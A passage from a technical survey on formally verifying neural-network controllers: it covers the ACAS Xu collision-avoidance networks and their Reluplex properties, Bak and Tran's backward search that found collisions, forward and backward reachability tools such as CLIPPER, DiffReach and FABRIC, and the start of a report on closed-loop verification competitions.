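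The designers restricted τ to nine values and trained one network for each combination of τ and previous advisory, 45 in total. Each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU nodes, and produces one score per advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

These networks were a proposed replacement for the table. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that development had so far focused on the table, and Bak and Tran still treated the networks as a prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). Neither paper reports that any aircraft in service uses the networks.

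### Ten properties

The developers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs as well, so they wrote ten input-output properties and used Reluplex, their simplex-based verifier, to search for violations.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 feet away and far slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 394,517 s |
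| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 s |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 28,156 s |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead at the same distance, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 12,475 s |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 19,355 s |
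| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 180,288 s |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 40,102 s |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 99,634 s |
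| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 19,944 s |

Property 1 alone took more than four and a half days of computing. Property 7 was harder still, although it concerns a single network, because it covers every distance, direction, heading and speed the network accepts. The other properties restrict most of these to narrower ranges.

Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 35 of 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was wrong and the networks stayed as they were. The other violated property, property 8, exposed a real fault. On the counterexample, the network disagreed with the lookup table, and simulations had already shown the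 same discrepancy. The developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Verification has since become much faster. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe includes the ACAS Xu set, with properties 1 to 4 checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools (nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN) settled all 186, including property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved 139 and falsified 47. PyRAT left one instance unsolved and CORA three. The time limits total about six hours, whereas the Reluplex runs that finished took about ten days. The hardware differed, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain. On the first instances in the competition's list, nnenum typically needed less than two seconds.

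Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the inputs, such as sensor errors, could change the advisory. They picked five arbitrary input points for one network and let every input vary by up to δ. At three points, the advisory stayed the same for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but could change for δ = 0.05.

That test covers only the neighbourhood of chosen points, and the ten properties cover only the regions that someone specified. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) derives regions from the training data instead. It groups nearby training inputs into clusters and splits any cluster whose members have different correct advisories, until each cluster has only one. A verifier then checks, for one wrong advisory at a time, whether the network gives that advisory anywhere in the cluster's region. On an ACAS Xu network,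 some regions were proved entirely safe and others were safe only against particular wrong advisories. "Safe" here means that the network agrees with its training labels throughout the region, which does not establish that following those labels keeps two aircraft apart.

### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

Whether a collision occurs depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them, but each of the ten properties covers only a single evaluation of a network. Properties 1 and 2 do not even determine the advisory, because they limit the score for "clear of conflict" without specifying whether another advisory scores lower.

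Property 3, which looks most like a safety guarantee, requires that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. But it applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the gap shrinks by at least 1,940 feet every second. From 1,800 feet, the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other in under 0.7 seconds. In that time even a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near miss from anywhere in the region that property 3 covers. Whether they enter that region depends on the advice given a minute earlier, which the property does not cover.

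Property 5 applies even later, when an intruder at the same altitude is between 250 and 400 feet away. Bak and Tran adopt the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, which is a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. Every state that property 5 covers already meets that definition.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion, over the full operating range. In their model, both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies in a straight line, and the ownship turns at exactly the rate the current advisory orders. Once a second, the network that matches the previous advisory and the current τ issues a new advisory. The model represents vertical motion only through τ, which either stays at zero because the aircraft share an altitude, or counts down by one each second.

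An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the limit of the networks' range. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally when τ is zero. The ownship's speed can range from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200.

The assumptions favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, and the ownship obeys every advisory immediately and exactly. It also flies straight whenever the advisory is "clear of conflict", although a real aircraft would be free to manoeuvre. Bak and Tran reasoned that a system that will face delays, noise and turning intruders should at least be safe without them.

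One verification method changes the system slightly so that it rounds the aircraft's state to a point on a grid before passing it to the network. All states within one grid cell then produce the same advisory, which the verifier can find by running the network once. The size and type of the network no longer matter much, because the verifier only runs the network and does not analyse its ReLU nodes.

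The car from the first section shows why they then worked backwards. Suppose its controller chooses once a second between holding the gap and closing at 10 metres per second, and sees the gap rounded to the middle of a 10-metre band, so every gap between 0 and 10 metres appears as 5. A collision within the next second requires a gap in that band and a decision to close, so the verifier runs the network once, on the input 5. If the network holds the gap, no trip that starts further back can end in a collision, however long it lasts. If the network closes, the verifier moves to the states one second earlier, with gaps from 10 to 20 metres, and runs the network on 15. It continues until it finds a band where the network holds the gap or reaches a gap at which trips begin.

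For the aircraft, the procedure is as follows:

1. Cut the set of all near collisions into pieces by position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether τ was constant or falling. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, compute the states one second earlier. Under a fixed advisory, one second of flight follows linear equations, so the verifier can calculate this set without approximating it.
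3. Find the grid cells that overlap the earlier set. Run on each cell the five networks that could have been active, one for each possible previous advisory.
4. Keep the cells where a network really gives the advisory that leads to the collision, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the cells that remain. If none remain, that piece is unreachable. If a remaining cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the verifier has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

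If every path traced back from an unsafe state ends without reaching a possible start, the rounded system is safe. This method checks far fewer cases than searching forwards from every possible start, because it follows only the states that lead to an unsafe one.

The verifier finds collision paths in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay them with the original networks. If a replay also ends in a collision, the original networks are unsafe. If not, they halve one of the grid sizes and try again. They prove that this process ends either with a collision of the original networks or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. The second outcome would not prove that the original networks are safe without rounding, so an aircraft relying on it would have to include the rounding step.

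### The collisions

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the verifier usually took less than a minute to find a path to a collision, and the aircraft also followed that path under the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters.

In the most troubling of Bak and Tran's cases, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (about 78 miles per hour) and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and if neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. When the distance falls to about 54,500 feet, the network issues a weak right turn advisory, which lasts 47 seconds. The turn brings the ownship back into the intruder's path, and after a few more changes of advisory the two are 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that the usual evaluation, which compares the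 number of near collisions in a large set of simulations with and without the system, can hide this kind of failure because a system can reduce the total while causing some collisions itself.

In another encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network orders a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. The network appears to have had enough warning but chosen the wrong turn, although Bak and Tran suggest that extending the system's range might fix the problem. By their figures, the ownship is about 6,200 feet from the intruder's line of flight when the first turn begins. At 140 feet per second, a strong turn follows a circle about 5,400 feet across, so the ownship could have held a strong turn in either direction without coming within 800 feet of that line. A weak right turn follows a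 circle twice as wide, which crosses the line.

The ownship was slow in both of these cases, so Bak and Tran looked for collisions at higher speed. They found one with the ownship at 964 feet per second and the intruder at 1,198, starting with τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, at 75 seconds. The case is marginal, since the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when τ reaches zero, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

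The last encounter lasts 159 seconds and involves a slow intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. Near the end, the network switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the angle that describes its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

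These collisions do not contradict the proofs of properties 3 and 4, which apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or faster. It was slower in all four encounters. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the lookup table, so their study does not show how many of the faults came from training and how many were already in the table.

Random testing misses some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and starting states drawn at random from the whole operating range. Each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. Nearly all involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, and every intruder flew at 928 feet per second or faster. Backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, random testing found an average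 of 0.07 collisions per batch, or seven in 150 million simulations.

### What they did prove

Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). With a finer grid, the verifier checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and every trail died out, so the rounded system is safe in that range under the assumptions above. When they lowered the range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the marginal collision at 964.

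The result covers every direction of approach and every intruder speed in the model, over encounters of any length. It has a gap, which Bak and Tran mention and leave for later work, because they check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet between checks, but the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so one aircraft could pass through the other's zone between checks. They say that standard methods for continuous time, which enlarge the sets slightly, could extend the analysis. The gap does not affect the collisions they found, since those happened at the moments they checked.

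Earlier analyses had reached favourable results on easier versions of the problem. Bak and Tran summarise a 2019 study by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of a related system, Horizontal CAS, which has fewer and smaller networks and a shorter range. Its networks receive the intruder's position as coordinates instead of as a distance and an angle, which avoids the jump in the angle at 180 degrees. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the inputs into about 74 million parts, bounded the networks' possible advisories on each, and followed the aircraft forwards in time. This let them guarantee safety, but only with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their method can also allow for sensor errors, delays and inexact turns, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out.

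The forward analysis took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved their own, larger rounded system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. That is about a hundredth of the computing time, but their proof assumes perfect sensors and immediate turns.

In 2021, Clavière and colleagues and Lopez and colleagues analysed the same 45 networks forwards. According to Bak and Tran, they verified specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. Nobody had covered the whole operating range, and the attempt to do so exposed the collisions.

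Bak and Tran did not retrain the networks. They suggest a longer range, and also a "do not turn" advisory because "clear of conflict" permits an aircraft to turn into danger. They also argue that rounding could appeal to certifiers, since a computer can check a rounded network entry by entry, like a large lookup table. The networks would still save memory but give slightly worse advice.

### Proving regions safe instead

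In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues (2015) analysed an ACAS X controller in lookup-table form. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. According to Katz and colleagues, the aim was to identify regions of inputs in which a collision cannot occur. The proof is symbolic, meaning that it works with formulas for the aircraft's motion and so covers all the values those formulas allow.

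The encounter with the wrong turn above illustrates this kind of reasoning. An ownship flying at speed v and turning at ω radians per second follows a circle of diameter 2v/ω. If the intruder flies straight and the ownship is more than 2v/ω + 500 feet from the intruder's line of flight, the ownship can hold the turn indefinitely without coming within 500 feet of the intruder. This is true for every ownship and intruder speed. It requires no grid or once-a-second checks, because the distance holds at every moment. The condition is conservative, since the ownship can often escape from states that don't meet it.

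With one such region for each advisory, an engineer could check whether a network ever gives an advisory outside that advisory's safe region, which is an input-output property. Katz and colleagues proposed an approach of this kind in 2017 to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. Because the network may change its advisory every second, the approach also needs an argument that after each second the aircraft is still in a state from which at least one advisory is safe.

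It is also hard to express in the linear format that the verifiers accept, because the ownship's distance from the intruder's line of flight is the nonlinear expression ρ·|sin(θ − ψ)|. Here ρ is the distance between the aircraft, θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its relative heading.

### What the case says about the first premise

The case for dropping the symbolic layer assumed that engineers can state the safety property over the network or over its closed loop. For ACAS Xu, the closed-loop property is that the two aircraft are never within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Bak and Tran showed that a tool can decide a version of this property across the whole operating range, and found that the networks violate it. The ten input-output properties were also exact, and tools can now prove or disprove all of them in hours, but nobody had shown that together they imply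 the closed-loop property.

Whether the system can be proved to always prevent a near mid-air collision depends on what the intruder may do. If the intruder is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it, the system can fail, as Bak and Tran acknowledge. They therefore assume that the intruder flies straight, which makes the property achievable but leaves out every encounter in which the other aircraft turns. The system's designers had instead estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision, which was about one in 10,000 in one set of simulations with imperfect sensing and control. Proving that such a collision never happens requires choosing which encounters count, and the proof doesn't cover the rest.

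The designers wanted to avoid needless alerts as well as collisions, but a system that sent the ownship on a wide detour every time another aircraft came into range would also satisfy the closed-loop property. Properties 6 and 10 rule out some of this by requiring "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant. Property 2 was meant to set a similar requirement for an aircraft that is already turning, but 35 networks violated it, and Katz and colleagues kept the networks and dropped the property. For property 8, they judged the network by whether it agreed with the lookup table. The engineers' closest thing to a full specification of when a turn is worth ordering was therefore the 2-gigabyte table that the networks were meant to replace.

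## Computing all states a neural-controlled system can reach

Because of Bak and Tran's rounding, their verifier did not have to analyse the ACAS Xu networks, but rounding changes the system, and the number of grid points multiplies with each added state variable. Most closed-loop tools leave the controller unchanged and compute which states the plant can reach under its control.

The reachable set at time t is the set of states the closed loop can be in at t, starting from a given set of initial states. Forward reachability analysis follows this set up to a fixed horizon, such as 50 control periods. Computing it exactly is rarely practical, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one.

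Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the safety test in *Closing the Loop*. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state at any time up to the horizon, neither does the true reachable set, so the system is safe until then. If the over-approximation does contain unsafe states, the test is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Proving that the system is unsafe requires a concrete trajectory that enters an unsafe state. To prove that a system reaches its goal, it is enough to show that the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal at some time.

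A tool that reported every state as reachable would be sound but useless, so most of the effort in this field goes into keeping the over-approximation small with a manageable amount of computation.

### One control period

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a typical calculation. For the cruise-control car, whose state is the gap and the relative speed, it runs as follows:

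1. Take a set that contains every state the car could be in when the controller runs.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using the linear bound propagation that verifiers apply to networks on their own. This gives a range that contains every acceleration the controller could choose.
3. Hold the action fixed. The controller issues one command and the car obeys it until the next, so the tool treats the acceleration as an extra state variable that doesn't change during the period.
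4. Enclose the car's motion over the period, usually in several shorter time steps.
5. Use the set at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

Step 4 is easy for this car because, under a constant acceleration a, the gap after t seconds is exactly p + vt + at²/2. Most plants have no such formula, so many tools guess an enclosure and check it.

Suppose a quantity x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, and the time step lasts 0.1 seconds. The tool takes x₀(1 − t) as a candidate formula, where x₀ is the starting value, and guesses that the true motion stays within 0.01 of it. It then substitutes the candidate and its margin into the equation of motion and integrates, which gives a new margin from −0.001 to 0.0065. Because the new margin lies inside the guessed one, the true motion stays within 0.01 of the candidate throughout the step.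 If the new margin had extended outside the guessed one, the tool would have widened the guess and tried again.

Such a band covers every instant. Other tools avoid the integration by treating the plant as if it moved in discrete steps. The comparisons by Akinwande and colleagues below do this, computing each new state as the old state plus its rate of change times the length of the step. A proof about this discrete model does not cover what happens between steps, or the difference between the steps and the plant's real motion.

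### Why errors grow

The simplified car from the first section, whose controller sets the velocity directly, shows how a careful calculation can still go wrong. The gap x is measured in tens of metres and starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The controller runs once a second and closes half the gap each time, so the action is u = −0.5x and the next gap is x + u.

A tool that stores only a range for each quantity finds that u lies between −0.55 and −0.45. It then adds this range to the range of the current gap and gets a next gap between 0.35 and 0.65. The true range is 0.45 to 0.55, because the next gap is always exactly half the current one. The tool's range is too wide because it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as the smallest gap with the strongest closing action, when the controller actually closes hardest at the largest gap.

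| Step | Computed gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.025 to 0.475 | 0.225 to 0.275 |
| 3 | −0.2125 to 0.4625 | 0.1125 to 0.1375 |
| 10 | −5.77 to 5.77 | 0.0009 to 0.0011 |

The real car never hits the one in front, but by the third step the computed range includes negative gaps, so the safety test is inconclusive. The computed width grows by 50% at every step while the true width halves. After ten steps, the computed width is about 11.5 and the true width is about 0.0002.

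If the controller closes a fraction k of the gap at each step, the true width is multiplied by 1 − k, but the computed width is multiplied by 1 + k. The calculation is therefore less accurate for controllers that correct deviations more strongly.

Linear bounds remove the error. If the tool stores the action as the formula −0.5x instead of a range, adding x gives 0.5x, and substituting the starting range gives 0.45 to 0.55. A real network is nonlinear, so the bounds will not be exact. If they place the action within 0.01 of −0.5x, the next gap is within 0.01 of 0.5x. The controller also halves old errors, so the total error never exceeds 0.02, however many steps the tool takes.

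That holds only if the tool also tracks the errors. Suppose it records the state after one step as "0.5x₀, give or take 0.01" and then treats the 0.01 as a plain range. The margin then grows as the whole gap did before, by half at every step, with a further 0.01 added each time, and reaches about 1.1 after ten steps.

### Shapes for sets of states

With several state variables, the tool also has to choose a shape for its sets, and the shape determines which relations between the variables the sets preserve.

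| Shape | Description | What it keeps | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One range per variable | The limits of each variable | All relations between variables |
| Zonotope | A centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1 | Linear relations | Curves and bends, which it has to cover with extra directions |
| Polynomial zonotope | A zonotope whose numbers may also be squared or multiplied together | Curved relations | Simplicity, since finding its exact limits is harder |
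| Star set | A centre plus directions, with linear inequalities on the numbers | The straight cuts that ReLU makes | Up to twice as many sets for each unstable neuron, if the tool stays exact |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an error range | Dependence on the starting state, including curves | The relations of everything that goes into the error range |

In the car example, a zonotope represents the gap as 1 + 0.1c and the action as −0.5 − 0.05c, with the same number c in both. The sum is 0.5 + 0.05c, which gives the true range. Zonotopes can represent later errors in the same way, each with its own number, so the controller's corrections act on those errors too. The number of directions grows with every step, so the tool eventually has to merge some of them, which makes the set larger.

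Boxes are least accurate when the set they enclose rotates. If a square of possible positions rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the tool encloses the result in a new upright box after each of eight such rotations, the true square is back where it began, but the computed one has 256 times its area. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. It matters for vehicles because steering rotates the set of possible positions.

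CLIPPER, the tool from Akinwande and colleagues, returns its sets as boxes. CORA, the zonotope tool from Munich, did better on the benchmarks where a vehicle's heading turns. For a unicycle (a simple model of a car with a position, a heading and a speed), CORA needed 13 seconds and CLIPPER 79. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason. CORA gave no conclusive result on two larger systems, a model aircraft with 12 state variables and a rotating rigid body with six, for which CLIPPER computed sets in 15 and 3.5 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures to the computation its richer shapes require, which increases with the number of variables and network size.

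### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also shrink its errors by splitting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one. This improves even the crude calculation for the car. Starting gaps of 0.9 to 1.0 give a computed range of 0.40 to 0.55, and gaps of 1.0 to 1.1 give 0.45 to 0.60. Together they cover 0.40 to 0.60, a width of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The computed range for each piece still widens by half per step, so getting the computed width down to 0.01 after ten steps would take about 1,200 pieces.

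The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. Splitting each variable into ten pieces gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for 12. In practice many variables need no splitting. A standard cruise-control benchmark has six state variables, the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars, but both accelerations start at exactly zero, so only four variables are initially uncertain.

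Shen and Chou measured the trade-off on a graphics processor, which can analyse many pieces at once. In one test, using eight pieces cut the volume of the computed set by 70% and took a little over twice as long. Splitting helped much less for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. With 512 pieces, the computed range for the position of the arm's tip was 13% narrower in one direction and 27% narrower in the other, and the computation took about seven times as long. Both ranges were still more than 40% wider than those from 100,000 simulated runs. The arm may be able to reach some of the extra positions, because simulation can miss extreme cases.

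### Branch and bound over controller and plant

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the branch and bound of network verifiers to the whole closed loop.

The plant is the obstacle, because network verification tools have built-in bounds for ReLU and a few other simple functions but not for functions like v·cos θ, a car's speed along one axis. CLIPPER computes upper and lower limits for such a function on a grid of points, then places one flat surface above all the upper limits and another below all the lower ones. These surfaces bound the function the way straight lines bound a ReLU node, so CLIPPER can link the controller and plant across all the time steps and pass linear bounds through the whole chain.

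The tool starts with the version that takes less computation. At each step, it bounds the controller and plant together, which already avoids the error in the car example, and stores the result as a box. If the safety test fails at some step, the tool recomputes that step using formulas that go back to the starting state, which preserves the relations between variables and between time steps.

CLIPPER can split the state of a neuron or the range of a state variable. It can also split the set of states partway through a trajectory, not only at the start. It must then compute new bounds for each half over the rest of the trajectory, because bounds computed for one half don't hold for trajectories that pass through the other. In a test with 96 pieces, splitting partway through gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

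Akinwande and colleagues tested the tool on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of the annual closed-loop competition. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, the controllers have 50 to 512 hidden neurons, and the horizons run from 10 to 50 steps. Four of the 12 requirements appear to be false, based on sampled trajectories. For those four, the team measured only how long each tool took to compute its sets. The table gives the times in seconds on the other eight for the tool, CORA, and OvertPoly, an earlier tool from the same group.

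| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 3.5 | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 865 | 265 | unsupported |
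| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 105.5 | 7.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unsupported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, and no other tool in the comparison proved either of the remaining two. CLIPPER's developers ran the comparison themselves. They converted the problems to jumping plants, a form in which some rival tools do not normally compete, and had to change CROWN-Reach's source code. However, they checked the other tools' settings against those the tools' makers had used in the competition, and corrected CORA's.

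The two navigation controllers do the same job, but CLIPPER took an eighth as long to analyze the one trained to tolerate small changes in its input (robust training). How a developer trains a controller can therefore affect analysis time as much as the choice of tool does.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these problems. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable during the first pass. At this scale, most of the looseness came from the plant, partly because many of the starting sets are tiny. The unicycle starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading and speed known to within 0.01, and drives about ten units. Covering a square one unit wide at the same resolution would take 400 such proofs, for that one narrow range of heading and speed. The spacecraft starts in a square 36 units wide, which may be why every tool failed on it although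 its motion is linear.

The cruise-control proof deals with a more realistic situation. It shows that when the car in front brakes, starting from a gap of 79 to 100 metres, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. However, the proof covers only five seconds of driving.

### Taylor models in parallel

Shen and Chou want a robot to compute reachable sets fast enough to use while planning its next move. Their tool, DiffReach, uses Taylor models on a graphics processor. An ordinary Taylor model gains terms very quickly as variables are added, so DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and at most one correction for curvature over time. Its storage then grows with the square of the number of variables.

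Earlier tools that combine Taylor models with network bounds usually convert the Taylor model to plain ranges before they analyse the network, which loses the relationship between state and action, as in the car example. DiffReach instead passes the linear formula into the network analysis and gets a linear formula back.

One test used a neural network with three layers of 96 nodes and random weights in place of a trained plant model. DiffReach was about 100 times faster there than a method that carries its bounds jointly through all ten time steps, but its reachable sets were slightly looser. On a continuous-time quadrotor model, DiffReach took about as long as the interval-based tool immrax, which overflowed to infinitely large sets in up to 95% of runs.

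The largest system that Shen and Chou report is a swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables, linked by a spring-like pull towards the centre. DiffReach computed the swarm's reachable states over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about 0.2 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. This is tight for so many variables, but it covers only two seconds of flight.

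Reachable sets were harder to bound over longer flights. When Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor runs to five times the original horizon, 42% of the continuous-time runs ended in infinitely large sets. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced that share to 24%. Among the runs that stayed finite, the median computed volume at the longest horizon fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume.

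They also used the tool during training. The computation is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the size of the reachable sets. This let them add a penalty for large sets to the usual training objective. The resulting controllers and plant models had much smaller sets and tracked their targets only slightly less well.

### Working backwards

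Backward reachability, which Bak and Tran used for ACAS Xu, starts from a target, such as the unsafe states, and finds the states that lead there. Without their rounding, the tool has to reverse the network, even though many states can produce the same action and the location of the earlier states is unknown in advance.

When disturbances such as wind act on the plant, a state can lead to several next states, so there are two sets to compute, the states that may lead to a target and the states that always do. Suppose the next value of x is 0.5x plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target runs from 0 to 0.4. The system may land in the target from any x between −0.2 and 1.0, but it always lands there only from x between 0.2 and 0.6. If the target is unsafe, the system has to avoid the wider range, whereas if the target is a goal, the system is guaranteed to reach it only from the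 narrower range.

The direction of the error also matters. A tool can safely enlarge the set of states that might lead to a collision, but for the states that are certain to reach a goal it needs an under-approximation, a set that lies wholly inside the true one.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes both kinds of set for plants with nonlinear dynamics. To get the outer set, its tool searches the operating range for the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system can reach the target in one step. The resulting box is loose because the bounds on the network and plant must hold over the whole operating range, so the tool repeats the search inside the box until the box no longer shrinks much. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, these repetitions made the box about 200 times smaller in volume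 and took 4 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

For the inner set, the tool samples points from the outer box and keeps those that end inside the goal in a forward calculation. It then fits the largest box it can among the points it kept, and accepts that box only if the whole box passes another forward calculation. BURNS, the only earlier tool for such plants, found larger inner sets on the easiest problem but none on the harder ones.

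FABRIC combines forward and backward calculation. For a unicycle with a horizon of 50 steps, it computes 47 steps forward from the start and three steps backward from the target. The system avoids the unsafe states if none of the forward sets touches them and the last forward set contains no state that could reach them within three steps. It reaches its goal if the last forward set lies inside the set of states that are certain to get there. The forward calculation therefore skips the last three steps, where its sets would be loosest.

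Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers of three sizes for each of three systems and compared FABRIC with a forward calculation alone. These are the times in seconds for the largest controllers.

| System | State variables | Controller | Forward alone, both requirements | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states | FABRIC, reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 layers of 200 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
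| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 1,000 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 128 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC settled both requirements in 794 seconds, 3.7 times faster than the forward calculation, which took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC is about seven times faster on each requirement separately, but that comparison is less fair because a single forward run settles both. On attitude control, FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward calculation to prove both requirements, and on the cart its extra work was wasted. FABRIC therefore helps on some hard problems, but its designers still choose by hand how many steps to take in each direction.

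### Controllers with memory

The controllers described so far choose an action from the current state alone. A recurrent network also carries hidden values from one step to the next, which helps when the current measurement doesn't contain everything the controller needs. The tool has to track these values along with the plant's state, because two cars in the same physical state may act differently if their hidden values differ.

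Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. They use this one set to find both the forward and backward reachable sets. For the car that halves its gap, the pairs after one step lie on a line, with the second number half the first. Fixing the range of starting gaps gives the forward set, and fixing the range of later gaps gives the backward set. For example, later gaps between 0.50 and 0.55 must come from starting gaps between 1.0 and 1.1.

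They store the pairs as a hybrid zonotope, a zonotope in which some variables can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations constrain them all. Each of these binary variables records whether an unstable neuron is active, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent every combination exactly. Every time step adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations for each unstable neuron.

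To limit the growth, Zhang and Xu cap the number of two-way choices. They replace the ReLU with a triangle, the straight-line enclosure bound propagation uses, in the neurons where this adds the least area. For example, the triangle has area 0.5 for a neuron whose input runs from −1 to 1 and 0.1 for one whose input runs from −0.1 to 2, so the second neuron's ReLU is replaced first. Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger, and a high enough cap makes it exact. They illustrate this over five steps with a network of ten hidden neurons.

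"Exact" here refers to a system in which a second recurrent network replaces the plant. Zhang and Xu assume that this network approximates the plant's real motion, and their reachable sets do not account for the approximation error.

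## Results of the closed-loop verification competitions

CLIPPER's test problems come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition held with the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Since 2019, one of its categories has covered neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 problems.

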